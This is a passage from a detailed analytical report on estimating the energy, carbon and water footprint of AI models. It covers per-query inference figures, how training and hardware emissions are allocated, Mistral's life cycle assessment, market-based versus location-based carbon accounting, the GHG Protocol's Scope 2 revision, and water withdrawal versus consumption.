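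They conclude that estimates made without batching or proper serving software overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. They got this range by comparing their own simulation with three earlier figures, one from AI Energy Score and two from the IEA. The top of the range is for Mixtral 8x22B, for which the IEA estimated 1.25 watt-hours and the simulation gave 0.06. But the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which imitates a busy commercial service, measured 0.11 for the same model after an adjustment for its number format, which would make the IEA figure about 11 times too high. The authors all work for Microsoft, which benefits if AI seems efficient, but the ML.ENERGY measurements also suggest that the earlier estimates were too high.

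Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, shows how far the methods can diverge on a single model:

| Source | Watt-hours per query | Requests at once | Equipment counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues | 1.10 | Eight (assumed) | GPUs, host, building overhead |
| AI Energy Score, adjusted by Oviedo and colleagues | 1.01 | One | GPUs |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.09 | Many (simulated) | GPUs, host, building overhead |
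| ML.ENERGY | 0.04 | Many | GPUs |

The queries differ too little to explain a 27-fold range. AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY both measure only GPUs, yet their results differ by a factor of 25.

Older estimates could also have been reasonable when they appeared. Oviedo and colleagues call a 2023 estimate of 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT query outdated. But if Gemini's median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours after a 33-fold improvement, it used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier, which is more than the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT.

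### Which errors push an estimate up, and which push it down

| Choice | Effect on the estimate | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, without serving software | Too high | 4 to 20 times, according to Oviedo and colleagues |
| Assuming Nvidia H100 chips when the provider has newer Blackwell ones | Too high | 1.5 to 1.8 times, from calculations per watt |
| Counting only the active accelerators | Too low | 1.7 times at Google |
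| Sampling only the most efficient data centres | Too low | 1.4 times at Google |
| Leaving out spare capacity and networking | Too low | 1.3 times in the Microsoft simulation |
| Leaving out classifiers, routers and tools | Too low | Unknown |

Some of these omissions overlap, so their effects can't simply be multiplied together. Each measured omission lowers an estimate by less than a factor of two, while ignoring batching can raise it by a factor of ten or more, so an outside estimate can leave out half the equipment and still be far too high.

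For a company that runs its own model, the benchmark may be more accurate. If a firm rents a large server for an internal chatbot that answers a few questions a minute, it has hardly any requests to batch, and the server draws power all night. Elsworth and colleagues found a similar effect inside Google, where prompts to little-used models took a disproportionate share of the energy. Applying Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt to the firm's chatbot would seriously underestimate its energy use.

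Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries can underestimate the total. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, although their median query uses only 0.31. Long answers raise the mean to about 0.56, and spare capacity and networking add the rest. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the daily total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. This may still be too low, because the simulation assumes that servers maintain their speed throughout very long answers, but real servers often slow down.

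### What other providers have published

Google's measurement is still the most detailed public one of a commercial service, but its data are from May 2025. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) contain no newer figure per prompt, and Google's sustainability page still gives the 33-fold reduction. The figure changed so much in the year before May 2025 that it may well be out of date.

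OpenAI's figure is about as old and much harder to interpret. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain which equipment or models the number covered. It looks about 40% higher than Google's, but Altman gave an average and Google a median, so the two figures don't show which service is more efficient. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* says only OpenAI and Google have disclosed energy per query. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) points out that Google and the French developer Mistral AI both published environmental figures per prompt but not their total usage. Outsiders therefore can't use those figures to work out either service's overall impact. ChatGPT's total can be roughly estimated, because Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion queries a day as of July 2025, which at Altman's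 average comes to about 0.85 gigawatt-hours a day.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced that a typical query to some of the largest models uses between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. The range comes from the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues of open models on well-run servers, not from measurements of Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant.

Microsoft has also compared Copilot's energy use with that of human workers. According to TechDefused's *Microsoft on AI adoption and sustainability goals and its new strategic guide*, five professionals took a median of 41 minutes to summarise a 3,000-word report and used 13.7 watt-hours of laptop energy. Copilot took about 45 seconds and used 0.29 watt-hours of data-centre energy, which Microsoft describes as 47 times more efficient. But the comparison leaves out the laptop of the person using Copilot. At the same power, that laptop would use about 0.25 watt-hours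 in 45 seconds, which nearly doubles Copilot's figure and cuts its advantage to about 25 times.

Ostrovsky's estimate for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is about 0.6 watt-hours, roughly twice the figures from Altman and the Microsoft simulation. It isn't directly comparable with either, because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

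## Sharing out training and hardware

Any per-query figure that includes a model's development, as Ostrovsky's does, has to divide one-time work among all the queries the model will ever answer. Life cycle assessment (LCA) does the same for factories and machines. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats a trained model as another capital good, a large investment that keeps producing output for years. LCA practice is to count capital goods unless analysts can show that their impact is negligible. The division is easy, but only the provider knows how much the model has been used, and even the provider has to guess its future use.

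### How many tokens share the training

The paper assumes that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) emits 10,000 tonnes, or 10 million kilograms, of carbon dioxide equivalent. If the model reads and generates 10 trillion tokens before the provider retires it, that is 10 million batches of a million tokens, so each batch's share of the training emissions is one kilogram.

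| Tokens served over the model's life | Training emissions per million tokens | Training's share of one customer's AI emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion (10^13) | 1 kg | 83% |
| 100 trillion (10^14) | 0.1 kg | 32% |
| 1,000 trillion (10^15) | 0.01 kg | 5% |

The last column uses the paper's worked example of a small company and changes only the token count. No frontier provider publishes that count. OpenAI has announced the total number of tokens it processes, as Fernandez and colleagues note, but a company-wide total doesn't give the lifetime use of any one model.

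The paper's central estimate is 100 trillion tokens, based on about 100 million daily ChatGPT users, 500 tokens per query and two years of service. At one query per user per day, those numbers give only 37 trillion. But ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, which at 500 tokens each would reach 100 trillion in 80 days, though more than one model answered them. All three rows of the table are therefore plausible.

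The 10,000-tonne figure is also poorly supported. The paper bases it on Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.3 70B, citing 11,390 tonnes and 7 million GPU-hours, but those two numbers can't both be for the same training. At the chip's maximum of 700 watts, 7 million hours would use 4.9 gigawatt-hours, which would emit about 1,700 tonnes on the average US grid. To reach 11,390 tonnes, the electricity would have to be more than twice as carbon-intensive as coal power, so the emissions figure probably covers several models. The disclosure therefore doesn't establish that training a frontier model emitted 10,000 tonnes, though one may well have emitted that much or more.

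When a model is little used, training can account for most of its emissions per request. Fernandez and colleagues found that emissions per request for OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, remained extremely sensitive to the number of requests until it had served tens of billions, which few university models will ever do.

A company could avoid forecasting by assigning each year's training energy to that year's users. Fernandez and colleagues cite figures from Meta and Google that put inference at 70% and 60% of their AI power consumption, so everything else would add 43% to inference energy at Meta and 67% at Google. Kim and colleagues cite a share of over 90% of the computing for language models, which would reduce the addition to about 11% or less. However, this method counts the energy used to train future models against current users, and it would count too much against them whenever a provider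 was investing heavily in its next model.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore recommends that developers report training emissions on a separate line for now. Customers can then replace the divisor used to share out those emissions when better information arrives, which they couldn't do if the provider had combined training with other emissions in a single figure per token.

### What counts as training

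Disagreement over what to include goes back to the first estimates. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues compared the emissions of training a language model once, of tuning it and of the whole research project, as López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. Strubell's team also estimated the emissions of a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many model designs. Two years later David Patterson and colleagues re-estimated the search's emissions using Google's own data on its hardware, data centres and electricity. Their figure was 88 times lower, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

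An outside estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost 100. But Patterson's lower figure left out the manufacture of the hardware. A 2022 study of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, included manufacturing, and its wider scope roughly doubled the estimate for training.

Most developers who report training emissions count only the final run, which produces the released model. This leaves out earlier experiments on smaller models, failed runs, searches for good settings and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by other models). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of developers' spending on research computing goes to final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.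 Denain and Wu used the amount of computation, the speed of the chips and rental prices to estimate what the final runs of the two companies' released models would have cost. They compared the results with an earlier estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including around $500 million on final runs.

López-Rauhut and colleagues could look much more closely at one model. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, gave them the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Over 40% of those runs failed, but most failed runs were short, so failed runs and debugging together took just under 14% of the computing. Designing and tuning the model took 71%. Safety analyses and ablation studies, which remove or change one component to see whether it matters, together took 11%, and the final runs took less than 4%. The whole project emitted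 an estimated 319 tonnes, so a report on the final runs alone would have included less than 13 tonnes.

The table combines these results with others that López-Rauhut and colleagues cite:

| Developer or model | Final training's share of development | Implied multiplier | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, earlier models | About 67% | 1.5 | Environmental impact |
| BLOOM | 31% | 3 | Computing, for part of the project |
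| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4 | Spending |
| OLMo, latest generation | 18% | 6 | Computing |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8 | Spending |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10 | Spending |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over 25 | Computing |

Novelty seems to explain some of the range. Moshi's fairly standard language model took about 6.5 times as much computing in total as its final run, while the main speech model, a new kind of system, took about 40 times as much. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, as Denain and Wu point out, so research may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The spending estimates are also very uncertain. Excluding video models, for example, would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%.

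If the 10,000 tonnes in the earlier example covered only a final run, and that run produced a tenth of development emissions, including the rest would raise every per-token figure for training tenfold. But assigning all of a year's research emissions to the models released that year would overstate their share, because some of the research will benefit later models. Whichever rule a developer chooses has to count each experiment exactly once.

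Training may also continue after release. ETSI counts initial training as part of making the system and continuous learning as part of using it. It asks analysts to report the two separately because they can measure initial training but have to estimate continuous learning.

### Models withdrawn early, adapted or distilled

Suppose a provider expects a model to serve 100 trillion tokens over two years, and tells customers to count 0.1 kilograms of training emissions per million tokens. After a year it replaces the model, which has served only 50 trillion. Customers have accounted for only 5,000 of the 10,000 tonnes emitted in training, and the correct rate would have been 0.2 kilograms. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* would spread the emissions over the model's actual life, and gives GPT-3.5, which GPT-4 superseded, as an example. This is sound in principle, but customers would have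 to correct accounts they had already published. A model that is never released has no customers to share its emissions, so no per-token figure will include them unless the developer assigns them to its other models.

Developers adapt foundation models for many purposes, so the training emissions must also be divided among the derived models. Suppose two companies each adapt the same model, whose training emitted 10,000 tonnes. One runs a chatbot that serves 90 trillion tokens, and the other runs a hospital search tool that serves 10 trillion. If each derived model is assigned half the emissions, the hospital tool's share is 0.5 kilograms per million tokens and the chatbot's is less than 0.06. If the emissions are divided by use, both shares are 0.1. ETSI mentions both the volume of use and the number of derived models in its method, but doesn't explain how to combine them.

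The developer of an open model can't see most of its use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) counts only the emissions of the French consortium that built Lucie, because unknown third parties can reuse and modify the model. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data, since one copy may go unused while another answers millions of questions.

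Distillation is the most contested case. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", which takes less computing than training the student without the teacher. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes that the student's footprint include the computing the teacher used to generate that output, but none of the teacher's own training. It compares this with recycled aluminium, where a manufacturer counts the energy for reprocessing the scrap but not the emissions from the original smelter. One advantage, according to the paper, is that the rule rewards developers for distilling models instead of training each one from scratch.

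ETSI, by contrast, asks for the earlier model's impacts to be shared whenever "knowledge transfer" feeds the design of a new one. The aluminium analogy also has a weakness, because scrap is left over from a product that somebody else wanted, whereas a provider may train a large teacher mainly to train its students. Suppose the teacher's training emits 10,000 tonnes and it serves a trillion tokens, while the student's emits 500 tonnes and it serves 100 trillion. Under the aluminium rule, the student is assigned 0.005 kilograms per million tokens, plus a little for the teacher's output, and the teacher is assigned 10. If they share all the training emissions by use, both are assigned about 0.1. A provider could therefore make its most popular product's training emissions per token look some 20 times lower by moving most of the training into a model that few people use.

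The aluminium rule is easier to apply when the two models belong to different companies. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. MiniMax could estimate the energy those exchanges used. At about 4 watt-hours each, the figure for a long reasoning query in Microsoft's simulation, the total would be roughly 50 megawatt-hours. But MiniMax cannot know Claude's training emissions or how many tokens Claude will serve. Sharing by use seems fairer when a provider distils its own models and has all the figures.

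### Chips, servers and the building around them

Manufacturing emissions must also be divided across uses, although a machine's useful life is easier to predict than a model's popularity. Nvidia puts the carbon footprint of making one H100, the chip used in many of the measurements above, at 164 kilograms. Memory accounts for 42% of it.

The simplest rule divides the chip's 164 kilograms by time, which over four years gives 41 kilograms a year, or 4.7 grams an hour. Fernandez and colleagues use a rule of this kind, assigning each job a share equal to its running time as a fraction of the hardware's usable lifetime. If that lifetime means calendar hours and the chip sits idle for half of them, the jobs will account for only 82 of the 164 kilograms. Dividing by the hours the chip works gives 9.4 grams an hour and assigns all 164 kilograms to jobs.

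Hardware emissions can also be divided by output. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that a chip processes 2.4 billion tokens a year, or only 76 a second. This gives 0.017 kilograms per million tokens, about a sixth of the paper's central estimate for training. A chip that handled many requests together could process far more tokens, which would proportionally reduce the emissions per token. The calculation also seems to cover only the chip, although the paper says that servers, racks, networking and buildings add another 25 to 40%.

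Even that addition looks low compared with the figures for Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer on which the consortium trained Lucie. Each of its servers has four H100s, which account for 656 kilograms by Nvidia's figure, and the rest of the server accounts for another 1,400. When Léobet and colleagues added storage, power equipment and cooling, the total for the 1,456 chips and everything around them was 2,169 tonnes. That is about 1.5 tonnes per chip, nine times Nvidia's figure for the chip itself. A research centre with large disk stores may need more equipment per chip than a commercial one, but counting only the chips would leave out most of the manufacturing in either case.

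Léobet and colleagues spread the servers over ten years, because the centre runs them hard for about six and then reuses them for lighter work. They spread storage over nine years, cooling over 20 and power equipment over 25. They divided the emissions by the hours the chips were in use and got 36.7 grams per GPU-hour, including electricity. Training Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours and so emitted 21.1 tonnes. Manufacturing, together with small amounts of leaked refrigerant and generator diesel, made up 46% of the machine's yearly footprint.

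That share depends heavily on how long the servers last and how clean the grid is. If the servers lasted only four years, as López-Rauhut and colleagues assume for Moshi's hardware, the share would rise to about 58%, and Lucie's total to nearly 27 tonnes. On the average US grid, electricity would emit so much more that the share would drop to about 5%. This helps explain why researchers on clean grids worry about manufacturing, while it often gets little attention in American estimates.

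Lucie also has two published training footprints. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gave 12.85 tonnes, based on a rounded total of 500,000 GPU-hours at 25.7 grams each. The later figure for the same model on the same machine is 64% higher.

Counting hardware also helps measure impacts other than carbon. López-Rauhut and colleagues also estimated the depletion of minerals and metals, and found that among the parts of a server, power supplies were responsible for most of it. A study that counted only GPUs would have missed the power supplies' contribution.

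### Mistral's assessment

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life cycle assessment of its Large 2 model that includes training and hardware. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment with ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The assessment follows AFNOR's method for frugal AI and uses location-based figures for electricity.

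| | Large 2, up to January 2025 | One 400-token answer from Le Chat, Mistral's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Minerals and metals | 660 kg of antimony equivalent | 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent |

Antimony equivalent measures how much extracting a material depletes known reserves, relative to extracting antimony, a scarce metal. Extracting one kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony equivalent, so the total for Large 2 corresponds to extracting about 280 kilograms of gold. The figures per answer exclude the user's device.

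It isn't clear what Mistral's totals cover. Mistral calls them the footprint of training, but also says that they apply "after 18 months of usage", which suggests that they include answering users' questions (inference). *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*, a summary of the study, combines training and inference into one figure, 85.5% of greenhouse gas emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues add that Mistral doesn't clearly mention research and development, which in other projects has ranged from a third of the total to nearly all of it. Mistral's announcement also gives no figure for electricity, so readers can't recalculate the emissions for a different grid.

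In the same summary, hardware's share varies widely by type of impact. Making, transporting and disposing of servers accounted for 11% of the emissions and 5% of the water, but 61% of the materials. Mistral says it had to approximate the impact of making GPUs because nobody has yet compiled a reliable inventory. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls on Nvidia and other companies in the supply chain to release more data.

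Mistral describes the 1.14 grams as the marginal impact of an answer, so it includes no share of the emissions from training. If the 20,400 tonnes are for training alone, spreading them over 10 trillion tokens would add 0.8 grams to each answer, and over 100 trillion, 0.08 grams. Mistral doesn't say how many tokens Large 2 has served.

It proposes three indicators for the industry: the total impact of training, the marginal impact of inference, and the share of inference in the whole life cycle. It suggests that the first two could be mandatory, while companies could keep the third private. But the third would let anyone calculate the missing divisor, which is the number of answers the model has given. For example, if inference made up half of Large 2's life-cycle emissions, its answers would have emitted 20,400 tonnes in total, the same as its training. At 1.14 grams each, that would be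 about 18 billion answers, or 7 trillion tokens.

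## Turning electricity into carbon and water

Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt is 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Mistral's for a 400-token answer is 1.14 grams. Part of the gap comes from how the companies converted electricity into emissions. Mistral used the average for the local grid, while Google used the power contracts it had signed. On the average US grid, the 0.24 watt-hours behind the Gemini prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times Google's total. Two companies can therefore report different emissions for the same amount of electricity, and their water figures can differ even more.

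### The same 100 gigawatt-hours, counted three ways

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year on a grid that emits an average of 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The location-based method multiplies these two figures to give annual emissions of 40,000 tonnes.

The market-based method bases emissions on what the operator bought. For every megawatt-hour that a wind or solar farm generates, a registry can issue a certificate, which the farm sells with the power or separately. The buyer can then count one megawatt-hour of its own electricity as having zero emissions. If the data centre buys 100,000 certificates, its market-based emissions are zero, although its electricity came from the same power stations as its neighbours'.

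Most of those certificates might come from solar farms, which generate nothing at night:

| GWh per year | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Clean power bought | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean power bought and used in the same period | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Hourly matching would compare all 8,760 hours of the year, but two periods are enough to show the effect. The operator bought certificates for 40 GWh more than it used by day and 40 GWh less than it used at night. If certificates count only against electricity used at the same time, 40 GWh of night-time use is not covered. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that adds 16,000 tonnes of emissions.

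The model card Meta published with Llama 3.3 reports training emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. The market-based figure is zero because Meta buys enough renewable energy each year to match all the electricity it uses. If matching were counted hour by hour and Meta's purchases covered only 60% of the training electricity, that figure would be about 4,600 tonnes.

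The card also shows why 11,390 tonnes looked too high for 7 million GPU-hours. That total covers all three models in the earlier Llama 3.1 family, which together used 39.3 million GPU-hours. The card lists 7 million GPU-hours and 2,040 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Both pairs of numbers imply about 415 grams per kilowatt-hour if the chips ran at maximum power, a plausible figure for an American grid.

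Specialists don't agree on which method to use for AI. The International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation L.1801 gives preference to market-based data, while Mistral's assessment used location-based data. Market-based figures reward companies for buying clean power, but they can hide growth in electricity use, because a company that doubles both its consumption and its certificates still reports zero emissions from electricity. Certificates also affect only Scope 2 emissions. Holder (2026) reported in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* that Amazon's emissions rose even though it had matched its global energy use with clean power.

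### Average and marginal emissions

The location-based figure depends on which average the analyst uses. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated where 403 of the country's largest data centres get their electricity. That electricity's carbon intensity was about 560 grams per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the national average of 369, because many of the sites are in regions that burn a lot of fossil fuel. Using the national average would therefore understate emissions by about a third for an operator with a typical mix of sites.

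To estimate how much emissions rise when somebody builds a new data centre, analysts use a marginal factor, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the power stations that respond to a change in demand. Even a perfect regional average wouldn't show this increase. Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and wind, which already run as much as they can, and 40% from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average is 180 grams, but if only the gas plants can produce more, each extra kilowatt-hour emits 450 grams. The estimate for a new data centre using 100 GWh would be 18,000 tonnes with the average and 45,000 with the marginal factor.

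The marginal factor can also be lower than the average. On a windy night, when a grid operator is switching off turbines for lack of demand, an extra training job may add almost no emissions. Engineers can therefore use marginal factors to decide when and where to run jobs that can wait.

Marginal factors are less useful for company accounts. If every customer on that grid multiplied its electricity use by 450 grams, their combined emissions would be two and a half times what the power stations emitted, whereas average factors add up to the right total. Marginal factors are also harder to check, because nobody can observe which power station would have run less if one data centre had been switched off, so analysts have to model it. The result also depends on the period being modelled. Extra demand this evening may mean burning more gas, but over ten years it may lead someone to build a wind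 farm or keep a coal plant open.

The GHG Protocol uses the term attributional accounting for dividing up actual emissions. Consequential accounting estimates how a decision changes emissions, and the Protocol is developing rules for reporting these effects in a separate statement.

### Gas turbines behind the meter

Some data centres generate their own electricity on site, or "behind the meter", instead of waiting for a grid connection. Roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity would be powered this way, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, and natural gas would power nearly 75% of that capacity.

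A grid average doesn't include these generators. If the invented data centre produced all of its 100 GWh from gas turbines that emit 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would emit 50,000 tonnes. A customer using the local grid factor would calculate 40,000 tonnes, or only 10,000 on a cleaner grid averaging 100 grams.

Ownership also affects where the emissions appear. If the operator owns the turbines, the emissions fall under its Scope 1, so a reader who looked only at Scope 2 would miss them. If another company owns the turbines and sells the power under contract, the emissions normally fall under the operator's market-based Scope 2. According to the white paper, the Scope 2 treatment of on-site power is unsettled, and there is no established convention for passing its carbon intensity on to customers. A provider could give customers this information by publishing one emissions factor for all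 the electricity a site uses, from the grid and from on-site generators.

### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol's current rules for purchased electricity date from 2015, and it began revising them in 2022. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), a working group of around 45 specialists spent two years on a draft, and the public could comment on it from October 2025 to January 2026.

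The draft kept both the location-based and the market-based method, but made the market-based one much stricter. Large organisations would have to match certificates and contracts to their electricity use hour by hour. Under the present rule, certificates and contracts only have to be as close in time as possible to the electricity use, and companies usually match them over a year. An organisation without hourly data could estimate it from a standard load profile (a typical pattern of use over the day). Smaller organisations could continue to match annually.

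Clean power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the user. At present a data centre in Virginia can use certificates from a wind farm in Texas, although Texas has a largely separate grid. If 20 of the 60 matched GWh in the example came from such a farm, they would no longer count, and the data centre's reported emissions would rise from 16,000 to 24,000 tonnes.

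Another proposal, which could matter just as much, would stop companies from using the average grid's emissions for unmatched electricity, the basis of the 16,000-tonne figure. They would instead use the "residual mix", the electricity left after other buyers have claimed their clean power, or a fossil-fuel factor if no residual mix was available. At 700 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 40 unmatched GWh would account for 28,000 tonnes. A company could lower this figure by counting its share of any clean power that its utility supplies to all customers as standard.

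For the location-based method, companies would have to use the most precise emissions factor that was free, public and from a credible source. Switching to hourly factors would probably change reported emissions little for a data centre that runs steadily day and night, but the results of Guidi and colleagues suggest that switching from a national to a regional factor could change them a lot.

#### Who wants hourly matching

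The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and 909 of the respondents rated the hourly rule. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks the ratings down by group:

| Respondents | Number | Support | Low or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit groups | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
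| Carbon data and software firms | 21 | 81% | 19% |

These numbers show how much resistance the rule would face, but not whether it is a good one. Respondents chose to take part, and almost half of those who rated the rule were companies, which would have to do the extra work and in some cases could no longer report zero emissions. The software firms, meanwhile, would be selling the tools. Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis in *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". That may be true of their general aims, but it is not true of their views on this rule.

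Among supporters of hourly matching, 96% chose as a reason that it better reflects how grids work and stops companies from claiming solar power at night. Many also expect it to direct money towards batteries and other sources that can supply clean power when it is scarce. Under annual matching, a buyer has no reason to pay more for a megawatt-hour at midnight than at noon.

Of the opponents, 87% feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power at all, and 86% objected to the cost and administration. Registries in many countries can't yet issue hourly certificates. 71% of opponents doubted that the accounts would become meaningfully more accurate, and some argued that electricity can't be traced through a grid at any interval. That is true, but hourly accounts can rule out a claim to have used solar power at midnight without tracing any electricity.

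The fear that buyers will leave the market is harder to dismiss because it depends on how companies react to higher prices. Supporters cited modelling from Princeton, TU Berlin and the IEA, while opponents cited papers from WattTime, RMI and the GHG Management Institute that discuss a shrinking market.

The draft also didn't require the clean power to be new. The invented data centre could buy 40 GWh of night-time certificates from a hydroelectric dam built in 1960 and report zero again, without adding any clean power to the grid. Some critics therefore wanted a third condition, incrementality, under which only newer projects would count. Adding it would make the rule more effective but harder to meet, so it would drive away more of the companies that already found the draft too strict.

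The specialists were divided before the public commented. In a working-group vote in June 2025, 46% fully supported the hourly requirement and over a third voted against it, according to the GHG Management Institute (GHGMI, 2025), which opposes the rule. Nine members of the group wrote *Alternative Position*, which would keep annual matching as the requirement and make hourly matching optional. A coalition of 66 organisations later asked for the same option, according to Morrison (2026) in *Coalition Aligns with Society Position on Scope 2 GHG Emissions Hourly Matching*. Supporters of the hourly requirement argued in an open letter released by the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, that a harder target makes a company's progress more credible.

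Large AI providers support both approaches. EnergyTag, a non-profit that writes standards for hourly certificates, lists Google and Microsoft among the organisations that support and help develop them. Amazon and Meta helped to found the Emissions First Partnership, which prefers that companies count the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever and whenever the clean power is generated. A wind farm that replaces coal in one region may avoid more emissions than a solar farm beside the data centre. But avoided emissions have to be estimated with a model, which raises the same difficulties as marginal emission factors.

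#### Where the revision stands

The GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board, which oversees the revision, discussed a compromise in July 2026. Companies would have two market-based metrics, one with strict conditions on time, place and new projects, and one with annual matching and broad or no geographic limits. Each would support different public claims. A supermajority favoured developing the idea in an informal poll, according to the minutes in the GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The board took no formal decision and hadn't settled whether both metrics would be compulsory. The invented data centre could report zero on the looser metric and at least 16,000 tonnes on the stricter one. Readers would have more information if the company publicised both figures.

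The revision is now part of a larger project in which the GHG Protocol (2026) is merging its company standards with ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization's equivalent. It plans to consult the public on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027. It proposes separate statements for physical emissions, for emissions adjusted by certificates and contracts, and for the effects of a company's actions. The final version is due in the fourth quarter of 2028, according to ESG Dive. The accounting firm KPMG advises companies to keep reporting under the current standards until then, so an AI provider can still use annual matching to report zero market-based emissions.

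Hourly figures may become common sooner because of new requirements from the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets. Wright (2026) reported in November, in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, that major energy users will have to disclose how closely their electricity matches renewable generation each hour. Google already tracks clean energy by the hour with time-stamped certificates, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

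### Water taken and water lost

A water figure can refer to withdrawal, the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or public supply, or to consumption, the part it doesn't return. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water in towers. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some and adds fresh water. If the invented data centre withdraws 160 million litres a year and sends 40 million to the sewer, it consumes 120 million.

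The difference between water withdrawn and water consumed is much larger at some power stations. A plant that pumps river water through its condensers once and returns it warmer may withdraw many times more than it evaporates. Withdrawals still matter because they can harm fish and leave the plant vulnerable to drought, but adding one company's withdrawals to another's consumption produces a meaningless total.

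Even water usage effectiveness (WUE) depends on whether the operator counts water consumption or withdrawal. At a PUE of 1.25, the data centre's computers use 80 of its 100 GWh. Its WUE is 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour the computers use if based on consumption, and 2.0 if based on withdrawal.

WUE covers only water used on site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion. Generating their electricity therefore used roughly 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, though such estimates depend heavily on how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs the analyst assigns to electricity. Wind turbines and solar panels use hardly any water in operation, so a provider's choice of power can affect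 its total water use more than its choice of cooling.

An operator can also reduce its WUE by moving the problem elsewhere. Suppose the data centre switches to cooling with fans and chillers, which uses almost no water but raises its PUE to 1.4:

| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 GWh | 112 GWh |
| Water consumed on site | 120 million litres | Almost none |
| Water consumed by power stations | 450 million litres | 504 million litres |
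| Location-based emissions | 40,000 tonnes | 44,800 tonnes |

Total water consumption falls and emissions rise, each by about 12%. Whether this is an improvement depends on where the water comes from. If the data centre is in a desert and the power stations are beside a large river, the desert town has 120 million litres more, and the power stations consume another 54 million from the river, which may have little effect on it. If the power stations draw on the town's aquifer, the benefit is much smaller.

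Life cycle assessments can account for this by weighting each litre by local scarcity. A widely used method called AWARE compares the water left in a basin, after people and ecosystems have taken what they need, with the world average. Its factors range from 0.1 where water is plentiful to 100 where it is very scarce. The 120 million litres would count as 60 million in a basin with a factor of 0.5, and 4.8 billion in one with a factor of 40. Analysts usually express both the weighted and the unweighted result in cubic metres, so a reader who misses the word "equivalent" could mistake the weighted figure for the actual volume, which in the second basin would be a 40-fold error.

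The weighting still hides some local effects. A yearly factor can make a basin look safe even though its rivers run low every August, when data centres need the most cooling. A town's pipes and treatment works may also be too small for a new data centre even if the river has plenty of water.

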